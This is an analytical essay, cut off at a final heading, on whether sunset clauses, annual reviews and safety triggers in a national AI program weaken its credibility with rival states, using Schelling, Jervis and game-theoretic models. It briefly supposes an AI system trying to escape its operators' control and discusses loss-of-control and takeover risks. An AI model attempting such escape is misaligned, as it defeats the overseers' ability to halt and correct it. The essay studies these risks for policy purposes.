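# Does making a national AI program easy to cancel weaken its credibility with rival states?

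## What it means for a program to be easy to stop, and who is watching

In a national AI program, a government pays for, and often directs, the development of advanced AI. Advocates usually compare such a program to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Lawmakers who set up such a program can also include ways to end it, and foreign governments will study those provisions. A rival might see an easy exit as a sign of weak commitment and decide to wait the program out. Or it might be reassured by the exit and race less hard than it would against a program that nobody could stop.

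Suppose a government passes a law creating a national AI program with its own data centers, a research staff, and long contracts with chip makers and AI companies. The program costs about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product a year, the share that *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. For the United States today, that is roughly $100 billion a year. The law contains three provisions for stopping the program.

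The program ends after five years unless the legislature votes to renew it. A date on which a program or legal authority ends unless renewed is called a sunset. With a sunset, supporters need a majority to keep the program, whereas opponents would otherwise need one to cancel it. A deadlocked legislature therefore ends the program by doing nothing.

Each year a board holds a milestone review, in which it compares the program's results with goals in the law, such as a target for computing capacity, and decides whether the next year's work goes ahead. The program could therefore lose its funding on a known date each year.

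The law also orders a halt if evaluators find that one of the program's AI systems has tried to escape its operators' control. A stated condition that ends or halts a program when met is called a termination trigger. It has no fixed date and might be met in the first month or never. Its effect depends largely on who makes the finding and whether a minister can overrule it.

An off-ramp is any planned way to stop or wind down a program, and a program designed with off-ramps from the start has built-in cancellability. Such a program differs from others in degree, since a legislature can repeal or defund any program, and can also extend a sunset date or rewrite an inconvenient trigger. Off-ramps change how fast a program can end and who has to act to end it.

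### Four audiences

The rival government's planners want to know whether the program will still be running in ten years, because that affects whether they can safely go slowly. They also want to know whether the program would slow down too if their own side held back, or use the time to pull ahead. Their answers can matter even if they are wrong. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its real power. A government that expects a rival's AI to neutralize its nuclear forces may attack first, even if that expectation is baseless.

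Allied governments may have built plans around the program. One might host a data center, while another gives up sales to the rival to support export controls. They want to know whether the program will survive the next election and whether its owner might trade it away in a private deal with the rival. Some will also fear the AI race and welcome a program that is easy to stop.

Private partners care more narrowly about whether the payments will last as long as the investment. A firm that needs eight years of revenue to recover the cost of a data center has little reason to build one for a five-year program, unless the contract compensates it for cancellation. Such a clause would reassure the firm without removing the sunset, but it would make the program more expensive to stop.

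Researchers want to know what will happen to their jobs in year five. Some will also ask whether the safety trigger would really stop the program, because they would refuse to join one that nobody could halt. Their view of the trigger also matters because they would be the first to see a dangerous result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that technical staff, as well as leaders, be able to start an emergency pause in a hypothetical project under direct US government control.

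These audiences watch one another. If engineers turn down offers and suppliers demand cash in advance, the rival's intelligence service will notice. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, warns that a government's costly signals (acts that would harm the government if it backed down) can contradict each other. If a minister tells investors that the program is permanent and tells the rival that it is provisional, both audiences will probably compare the speeches.

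### Two meanings of credibility

*Credibility Matters*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, defines credibility as the degree to which other actors believe a state's threats and promises. For a national AI program, this covers whether a rival believes the program will continue under pressure, such as a budget fight or an embarrassing failure, and, separately, whether it believes the program would stop if both sides agreed to stop.

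Whether others believe the program will continue depends on how they judge the state's resolve, which here means its willingness to bear costs to reach its goal. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) cites a different definition, based on the largest risk of a breakdown in bargaining that a state will run. Willingness to bear costs fits better for a program that must be funded every year. Whether others believe the program would stop depends on reassurance, which means convincing a rival that the state will not exploit the rival's restraint. Either belief requires a credible commitment, a promise or threat that others expect the state to carry out when the time comes.

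An official in the rival's capital who thinks the program is fragile can cite its five-year sunset as a reason to be patient, while a colleague who fears the program can cite it as evidence that the other side has not committed to racing forever. If the two governments reached an agreement in year four, the leaders could let the law lapse instead of having to dismantle a permanent institution.

Research on coercion, in which one state uses threats to change another's behavior, has found a similar tension. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and highly credible threats can fail when the target doubts that compliance will spare it. He calls this the assurance dilemma, in which making a threat more believable also makes the promise of restraint harder to believe. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, estimates that strong states' coercive demands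 succeed only about a third of the time, and illustrates the argument with efforts to end nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. An AI program makes no explicit demand of anyone, so these cases apply to it only by analogy.

Making a program easier to stop does not always reassure a rival. If the safety trigger is so vague that officials can invoke or ignore it as they like, the rival has some reason to doubt that the program will last and hardly any reason to expect restraint. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint strengthens the assurances. A clause in a statute does not give a state that reputation.

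### Schelling on removing one's own way out

The argument against easy exits goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

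The device fails if the seller cannot see the bet, or if he can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling drew the same lesson for threats: any loophole that the other side can see makes the threat less believable. He later applied the argument to armies in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An enemy may keep advancing on a force that has a bridge behind it, because he expects the force to retreat across it. If the force burns the bridge, the enemy must decide whether to fight opponents who cannot leave. Schelling thought allies' confidence in the United States depended on the same process of giving up options that it might find too attractive in an emergency. On this reasoning, a sunset clause leaves a government a way out that rivals may expect it to use.

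Schelling also wrote about binding oneself to hold back, which people who cite only the burned bridge tend to leave out. He pointed out that a corporation benefits from the "right" to be sued, because without it nobody could safely lend the corporation money. Agreements need promises of this kind whenever one party would have a reason to cheat. Threats need them too, since "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who stops is safe. A government that has made its AI program impossible to stop can therefore no longer offer a rival anything in return for stopping.

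By this standard, though, the imagined law is a weak promise. The rival is not a party to it and cannot enforce it, and the legislature could renew the program on the last day, after the rival had slowed down. A reciprocal trigger, which operates only if the rival also stops or holds back, would come closer to what Schelling meant, but both sides would still need observable evidence of compliance. The yearly reviews may be more useful here than the sunset. Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into small consecutive ones so that neither side risks much at any step, and two governments could in principle trade restraint one year at a time.

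### Jervis on the security dilemma

The argument that easy exits calm a rival draws on political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

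States in this position can end up racing even when none of them wants to. Jervis explains this with Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may still chase the rabbit because he is unsure of the others. States have the added difficulty that leaders cannot bind their successors. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it recommended building. It left out the case in which neither built.

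Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He cites the American dispute over a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. This suggests that a government able to restart an AI program quickly would have less to fear from stopping it.

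Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) discusses two models of how wars start, the deterrence model and the spiral model. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, both attribute war to states that wrongly expect their policies to make an opponent comply. In the deterrence model, the mistake is being too soft, which an aggressor takes as weakness. In the spiral model, the mistake is being too tough, which a frightened state takes as preparation to attack. Which model fits depends on whether the rival would rather race alone or share restraint, not on how a sunset clause is worded.

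### The two positions at full strength

Schelling's logic, applied to AI, supports a case against making a program easy to cancel. A rival needs only to be still working when the other program stops, even if its own program is no better. A published end date tells the rival's leaders how long they must hold out, and each annual review gives them a chance to influence the result. Partners and researchers also know the date. If they expect cancellation and hold back their money and careers, the program misses its milestones and the board cancels it. A rival also has no reason to make concessions in exchange for a halt it expects to happen anyway, so a government that wants a mutual stop should first make clear that it will not stop alone.

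The case for making a program easy to cancel starts with the rival's fear. Leaders who face a program that nobody can halt have to plan for its success, so they race or try to sabotage it, even if they would have preferred mutual restraint. Their response then confirms the first government's suspicions. Standing firm cannot break this cycle, because a rival gains nothing by holding back if the program will continue regardless. Published procedures for halting the program give the rival a reason to hold back, because they show that the government has the legal means to stop and has decided in advance who may use them. Without these, an offer to halt is not credible. Dangerous AI also threatens the country that builds it, so a government that would stop because of its own safety findings is acting in its own interest, which a rival can believe more easily than goodwill.

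### What writers on AI programs have said

Few writers apply either argument directly to a sunset in an AI program. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to proposing a full set of off-ramps. Her project would define risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and would have to make an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage. Its leaders would keep the option of abandoning the rush to AGI altogether. She also proposes a geopolitics division to prepare for diplomacy with adversaries and a separate effort to develop ways to verify international limits. None of her seven features is an end date, and she wants to keep options open mainly because researchers may not learn in time how to make very capable systems behave as intended.

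Other work addresses parts of the problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that an American national project would alarm other countries but might make a later halt easier, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says it is unclear how the United States would exit a state-backed race with China. The possible endings it considers include imposing American will through a decisive advantage and handing control to AI systems that may not share human goals. Chessen and Martell expect an open civilian program modeled on Apollo to carry less risk of a militarized race than a secret one. Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing among the inducements that could persuade a rival not to attack AGI facilities.

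Anyone who wants to argue about stopping rules for AI therefore has to piece the debate together from work on commitment, proposals for pauses and theories of arms races. Writers on the same race disagree about where the danger lies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks it is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race might be steadier. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, reviewing each year whether to continue a program could add to the uncertainty, unless the reviews are open enough for a rival to follow. The yearly chance to stop is still worth having if Brundage is right, even if it makes the country look somewhat less resolved.

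## A worked model of a rival that can wait or hold back

In the 1980s, economists studied the effect of easy exit for firms rather than governments. A company can try to keep competitors out of a market by being the first to put a product or store in every good position. *Credible Spatial Preemption* (Judd, 1985) showed that this can fail if the company can easily withdraw.

Suppose one company owns the only two gas stations on a road, and a competitor builds opposite the northern one. The two stations cut prices until neither makes money, and the cheap gas also draws drivers away from the company's southern station. The company can stop the damage by closing the northern station, because the competitor will then raise its prices. The competitor can predict this before building, so the northern station does not keep it away. In Judd's model, a monopoly is less likely to survive when exit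 is cheap, when the products are close substitutes, or when sellers of the same product compete fiercely.

A government that can easily cancel its AI program resembles this company only if it also has a reason to cancel. It might have one if the program took chips, electricity and engineers from the country's armed forces or private AI companies, and a rival's progress kept increasing the amount the program needed. Without such a reason, the government might not cancel even though it easily could.

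Later economists found ways for the company to keep a rival out. Judd's result comes from a market with two locations. Murooka (2013), in *A note on credible spatial preemption in an entry–exit game*, placed the stores around a circle and found that filling the market can deter entry if the company has enough stores and customers' travel costs rise in proportion to distance. In a 2010 working paper, Murooka put the number at five or more for some levels of entry cost. A government that spreads its AI work over many projects might similarly cancel a few at a review without leaving the field to a rival. Hadfield (1991), in *Credible Spatial Preemption through Franchising*, showed that a company can also deter entry by letting independent franchisees set prices, under contracts that neither side would want to renegotiate.

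Wickelgren (2000), in *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence Strategies*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, found that the possibility of exit weakens some ways of deterring competitors and strengthens others. For example, an inefficient firm may keep its price low to pass for an efficient one. A firm that can leave when a competitor arrives loses less if it is found out, so it bluffs less often. A low price is then better evidence of low costs, and competitors who see one are less likely to enter. Total entry can still rise, because more firms reveal that they are inefficient. By the same reasoning, a legislature that renews an AI program it could have let lapse gives a rival better evidence of resolve than one that never had to vote.

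Wickelgren also considered a firm that does not know how strong its competitor is and might leave if the competitor turned out to be strong. In this case, raising the competitor's fixed costs does not reduce entry. Only stronger competitors would then find entry worthwhile, and the firm would be more likely to give up against them, which makes entry attractive again. The firm can deter entry only by making it more profitable for itself to stay, for instance by paying costs in advance through long leases or employment contracts. Wickelgren adds that such contracts work less well if the parties can renegotiate them. If the same holds for AI, export controls that make a rival's program more expensive may do less to discourage it than long contracts with one's own chip suppliers.

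### A rival that waits

A short calculation determines whether a rival should try to outlast the program. All the numbers in the model are illustrative.

A rival government must decide whether to stay in the race for three more years, until the program's end date. Staying costs it 10 a year. The rival wins a prize worth 100 if the program ends and nothing if the legislature renews it. Let q be the chance that the program ends if the rival keeps racing. Staying is worth 100q − 30 on average and dropping out is worth 0, so the rival stays if q is greater than 0.3. The rival may therefore find it worthwhile to wait even if it thinks the program will probably survive.

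A more distant end date makes waiting less attractive. At the same yearly cost, a rival facing a date eight years away would wait only if q were above 0.8. Money already spent doesn't affect the rival's decision, so after two years of the original three, with only 10 left to pay, it will stay if q is above 0.1. A government that wants to discourage waiting therefore has to act early, perhaps by renewing the program well before the deadline.

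Annual reviews change the result only slightly. If the program had the same chance of ending at each of three yearly reviews, the rival would stop paying as soon as the program ended. The rival would stay if that chance were above 0.1 per review, or about 0.27 over the three years.

The reason for ending the program matters more. Suppose evaluators halt it because they find the technology dangerous to everyone. The rival would then be ahead in developing something that may harm it too. If that cuts the prize to, say, 40, the rival needs q above 0.75 to stay.

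Most programs could end for more than one reason. Take a program with a 10 percent chance of losing its budget and a 40 percent chance of a safety halt. Waiting for it to end brings the rival 10 + 16 = 26 on average, less than the cost of 30. If the whole 50 percent risk came from the budget, waiting would bring 50. The difference depends on the rival believing the safety finding. If the rival's officials suspect that the evaluators were covering for a budget problem, or that the danger came from one laboratory's mistakes, the prize after a safety halt is still close to 100.

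Raising the rival's costs seems to help, since at 15 a year the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.45. But Wickelgren's result is a reason for caution, because the rivals that stay at the higher cost are the strongest. A government facing a strong rival may be more inclined to quit, which would also raise q.

### A rival that might hold back

Another kind of rival would be content if nobody raced. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to it, racing alone 3, both sides racing 1, and holding back alone 0. This is a trust dilemma, like Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone but races if it doubts that the other will hold back.

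Let p be the chance that the government running the program holds back when the rival does. Under a plain end date, the government's decision does not depend on the rival's behavior, so p is also the chance that the government holds back if the rival races. Holding back is worth 4p to the rival, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The rival holds back if p is greater than 0.5.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Racing is now worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one more than the 4p from holding back. The rival would therefore race at any value of p, even if it were certain that the program would end on schedule.

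The result changes if the government makes stopping conditional on the rival stopping. Let q be the chance that the government stops while the rival races, as in the waiting example. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is then worth 1 + 4q to the rival, so it holds back if p is more than 0.25 above q. In the trust dilemma, it holds back if p is above 0.25 plus half of q. If the government never stops while the rival is racing, q is zero, and the rival holds back in both games if p is above 0.25. NATO attempted this sort of condition in 1979, when it offered to cancel its planned missiles.

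### How each off-ramp changes the numbers

A plain end date raises both p and q. A reciprocal trigger mainly raises p, because it works only if the rival stops too. A safety trigger can raise both, but it also lowers the value of being the last program running. The table lists plausible values for each provision and shows how three rivals would respond.

| Provision | p | q | Rival waiting for the program to end | Rival in a trust dilemma | Rival in a prisoner's dilemma |
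|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that is hard to cancel | 0.2 | 0.2 | Drops out | Races | Races |
| Plain end date | 0.6 | 0.6 | Stays in | Holds back | Races |
| Reciprocal trigger | 0.6 | 0.1 | Drops out | Holds back | Holds back |
| Safety trigger that the rival believes | 0.6 | 0.6 | Drops out | Holds back | Holds back |

The safety trigger works in the last column only under the assumption that the finding cuts the value of racing alone by as much as it cut the prize, from 5 to 2. That makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

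A plain end date encourages a rival that is waiting and reassures one that would prefer mutual restraint, so each argument about easy exits is correct for one kind of rival. A government that does not know which kind it faces takes a risk by writing an end date into law. In theory, the reciprocal trigger avoids this risk, but only if the rival believes the government would carry out both parts of the condition.

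### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is secrecy. A rival could announce a halt, wait for the program to stop and continue in hidden facilities. Suppose the government always stops when it sees restraint, never stops when it sees racing, and detects a secret effort with chance d. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that cheats gets 5 if undetected and 1 if caught, or 5 − 4d on average. Honest restraint brings 4, which is better than cheating if d is above 0.25, so inspectors would need to catch only a little more than one cheat in four. However, the government gets 0 when it misses a cheat, so it might refuse a trigger that catches so few.

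Either side may also misjudge the other. If the true q is 0.2 but the rival believes it is 0.4, the rival stays in because it expects to gain 10, and it loses 10 on average. The race continues for three years because of this mistake. Even a government that knows it will renew its program can face a rival that read the end date as a promise to leave. The withdrawal dates announced for Afghanistan between 2009 and 2014 raise a similar problem.

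Restraint is harder when a state faces more than one rival. If a single state racing removes the benefit of restraint for everyone, a state that needs to be 50 percent sure that a lone rival will hold back needs to be about 71 percent sure of each of two rivals, assuming they decide independently. A state that waits until the program is cancelled may also lose the race to a third state.

The model also has each side choose once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the think tank RAND, examines repeated choices. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides know which round is the last, both race in every round. Neither has a reason to hold back in the final round, so neither can reward restraint in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows when the last round will come, patient governments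 can sustain restraint by threatening to race later. Two governments that treated a fixed end date as the end of their dealings would therefore have trouble cooperating before it. A renewable date, or a review with no fixed final year, avoids some of this problem.

Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. In their version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and when cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime.

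### Which game the AI race is

Much of the argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable around the time of superintelligence, because a country could break out of it and a lead of a few months might be permanent. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

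*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and disputes the arithmetic. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 and losing control of the winning system is worth −9. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, a state that races alone expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it gets if nobody builds. At 20 percent it expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it would rather nobody built. The race becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of losing control is above 10 percent. That threshold reaches Ash's 50 percent only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

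How bad it would be to lose the race to a rival affects how much trust restraint requires, but not the crossover, because a state that races alone cannot lose to a rival. If losing is as bad as winning is good and the chance of losing control is 12 percent, the game is a trust dilemma, but a state needs to be about 81 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent, it needs to be about 44 percent sure. So just above the crossover, governments could still find the race almost as hard to leave as a prisoner's dilemma.

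Readers of the post questioned its payoffs. One suggested that winning might be as good as catastrophe would be bad, if the winner could shape the long-run future. The same reader added that individual leaders might hope to live far longer if superintelligence came soon. Either point would raise the crossover. The author replied that most government officials do not consider life extension, though the heads of AI companies might.

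In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing lead to a trust dilemma. Those who favor racing assume that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman, like Mueller, think a nuclear-armed rival might then attack first. Such a large advantage would also probably require very fast progress, leaving less time to learn how to control the system. If the project succeeded, the few people running it would also have decisive power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, because of these dangers, a state would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same.

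Their example payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Read the usual way, the printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, but the text makes the order clear. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 percent sure its rival will do the same. They chose the numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, so the low threshold is not evidence that real governments face such a dilemma.

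Another example shows why a government might race to build ASI while fearing it. The government thinks that building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds. If it came to believe that the chance of China building was below 10 percent, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

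Katzke and Futerman discuss commitments to cooperate if the other side does, which is how a reciprocal trigger would work. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and they put more weight on verifying that the other side is complying. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. An ASI project might be easier to check than most, because it would need huge data centers that satellites can see and that governments could keep apart from military systems. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

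The argument should persuade only people who accept its premises. A government that wanted better AI for economic growth, or expected military gains to come gradually, could reject the premise of a decisive advantage and the dangers that follow from it. That premise also weakens the case for easy exits, because it raises the value of outlasting the program. If that value were 1,000 instead of 100, a rival that thought it could control the technology would wait whenever q was above 0.03.

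In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues work out when a moratorium on ASI would serve a state's own interest. They were answering critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that says a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and they measure the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

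In the model, two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome.

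The result is less encouraging when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With a catastrophe cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it has little chance of winning any other way. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It resembles outlasting, but it results from the two states' relative positions and can happen even if neither state's law sets an end date.

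A pause in this model also differs from cancellation because a state that pauses can still win, and two evenly matched states that both pause each keep half the chance of winning. The results therefore fit a halted program with restart capacity (the people, facilities and plans that would let it resume quickly) better than one that closes for good. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Roussel and colleagues list further limits. They assume a single choice by two states, treat the harm from a catastrophe as known although governments may disagree about it, and ignore elections and other domestic politics. They think the room for a moratorium is small now but growing as experts and the public become more worried. Two of the co-authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

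Abraham and colleagues take a position between the two camps, despite their title. They compare what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone with the harm to both countries from a riskier AGI. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain is then 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 16. If the harm is greater, mutual caution is stable, provided each country can be confident that the other is cautious too. Abraham and colleagues expect governments to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and can check what the other is doing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to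 a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The two models differ on whether one state can reduce the danger by being careful. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the full danger arrives as soon as either country accelerates, so a country facing a racing rival gains nothing by being careful. If that is right, a government has little reason to stop on its own, and a rival should doubt that it would. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a careful state that wins has made everyone safer. A government might then halt because of its own safety findings even while its rival continued, which makes the safety trigger easier to believe.

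These models all assume that the rival wants to win the race. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium*, the same group's essay explaining its paper, objects that the race is mostly an American idea and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models through its industry. Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that China may care more about adopting AI than about building the most advanced models. A Chinese government with those priorities would see less value in outlasting an American program and would give up less by holding back.

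## Experiments on which promises and threats rivals believe

The worked model assumed the rival's beliefs about the chance p that the program stops if the rival does, and the chance q that it stops while the rival races. Real officials have to estimate these chances from what the other government says and does. Political scientists have run experiments on how people make such judgments. Most of the experiments deal with threats, and they concern territorial disputes and arms buildups, so they apply to an AI program only by analogy.

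A threat that costs nothing proves little, because a bluffing government can make it too. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways of making a signal costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) pointed out that the two differ in when the government bears the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining those two features gives four kinds of cost.

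A government pays a sunk cost up front and cannot recover it whatever it does next, as with the money an AI program spent on last year's training runs. It incurs a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. For example, a minister who publicly pledges to run the program for ten years loses nothing by the pledge unless he cancels. The government pays an installment cost later whatever it does, such as the rent on data centers under a ten-year lease that it cannot break. It pays a reducible cost now and recovers some or all of the money by keeping its word. For example, if it buys ten years of electricity in advance, it gets the value back only by running the program.

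Most real signals combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. If a government could stop paying an installment cost, it may also need a tied-hands cost, such as a penalty for default, before anyone believes the signal.

Quek sees an example of reducible costs in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Shortly before proposing a settlement by letter, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received an intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Such preparations would have made a war less damaging for the United States, which made its threat to fight easier to believe. Other alarming reports reached Khrushchev at the same time, so the hospital report may not have been decisive.

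### Quek's experiments

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute, in which Country X threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw. As outside observers, they rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

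Quek assigned each person at random to one kind of cost and one of three cost levels (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly). This made twelve groups of about 140 people each. In the sunk-cost version, X had already paid and could not recover the money. In the tied-hands version, X would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat. In the installment version, X would pay over time whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had already paid and would get everything back if it carried out the threat. The table gives the average ratings.

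| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, low-cost threats were rated slightly lower than free ones, though chance could explain each drop. High costs raised the rating by 0.85 for sunk costs and 0.46 for tied hands. For installment costs the gain was only 0.35, and a difference that large would occur about 15 percent of the time even if the cost had no effect. Quek suggests that people discount future payments. For reducible costs, each step up in cost raised the rating by about 0.9, and chance is very unlikely to explain either increase.

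In the abstract of the 2020 working paper, Quek claims that every kind of cost can improve credibility when it is high, though for installment costs this holds only in comparison with a low cost. Quek also reports there that "only" reducible costs help when they are low. Quek's 2021 article keeps the finding about reducible costs but drops the word "only". The softer wording is safer, because three experiments that found no benefit from low costs do not prove there is none.

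A threat with a low reducible cost was much more believable than its free version, but partly because that version scored 3.11, the lowest of the four free threats. At 4.04, it was no more believable than a threat with a low tied-hands cost, at 4.18. The four free threats described nearly the same situation, yet their ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone changed people's answers by more than any cost except a high reducible one. High reducible and high tied-hands costs scored almost the same, which makes sense because under either arrangement, if Z refuses to withdraw, X loses 10 by backing down and nothing by fighting.

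Low-cost signals also failed to sway opponents in an earlier study by Quek, in which people played a bargaining game for money. Players with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay for a signal, which cost 2 on a scale of 10, but opponents were equally likely to give in whether or not the player had paid. Fearon had suggested that small costs might not work because a determined state would send the largest signal it could, so a smaller one looks like weakness.

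These are Americans' judgments about unnamed countries, and a rival's planners have far more information and far more at stake. Quek cites a 2018 study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer as one reason to think the difference in their judgments may be modest. In that study, a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

### Why a promise to hold back is harder to believe

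Quek tested threats, which correspond to a government insisting its program will continue. A rival deciding whether to hold back also has to judge a promise to stop. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that such promises are systematically harder to make believable. A government has an incentive to exaggerate its determination when making a threat and its harmlessness when offering reassurance, and Yoder identifies three reasons why false reassurance is harder to detect.

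One reason threats can be easier to believe than promises is that power changes. A rising state that threatens war today will be even more willing to fight when it is stronger, so its threats become easier to believe. A rising state that cooperates today may be doing so only because it is weak. It also has a strong reason to pretend to be friendly, since stronger states might otherwise act to stop its rise. Yoder thinks this is why American officials had such trouble reading China's intentions in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have cooperated.

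Reassuring a rival is risky even for an honest state. A government that means its threat can stake its reputation on it with little risk, because it doesn't expect to back down. To show that it means a promise of restraint, though, it has to cut its forces or accept inspections, which leaves it more exposed to the rival and to third countries. Even peaceful governments may therefore offer only small concessions, which hostile governments can easily match.

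The last reason is that a rival may not know why a government is cooperating. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea, which might reflect national identity, natural resources, or an ambition to dominate trade routes. The United States would care about some of these far more than others. With an AI program, a rival could instead be unsure why a government is showing restraint. A legislature might adopt a sunset clause because it worries about losing control of AI, or because a few members want to save money. Only the first motive suggests that it would stop its program if the rival did the same.

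Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. In formal models, signals can still be partly informative while power is shifting, and that is often enough to avoid a full preventive war. A declining state can help by taking limited precautions whatever the rising state does, because a hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly.

### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

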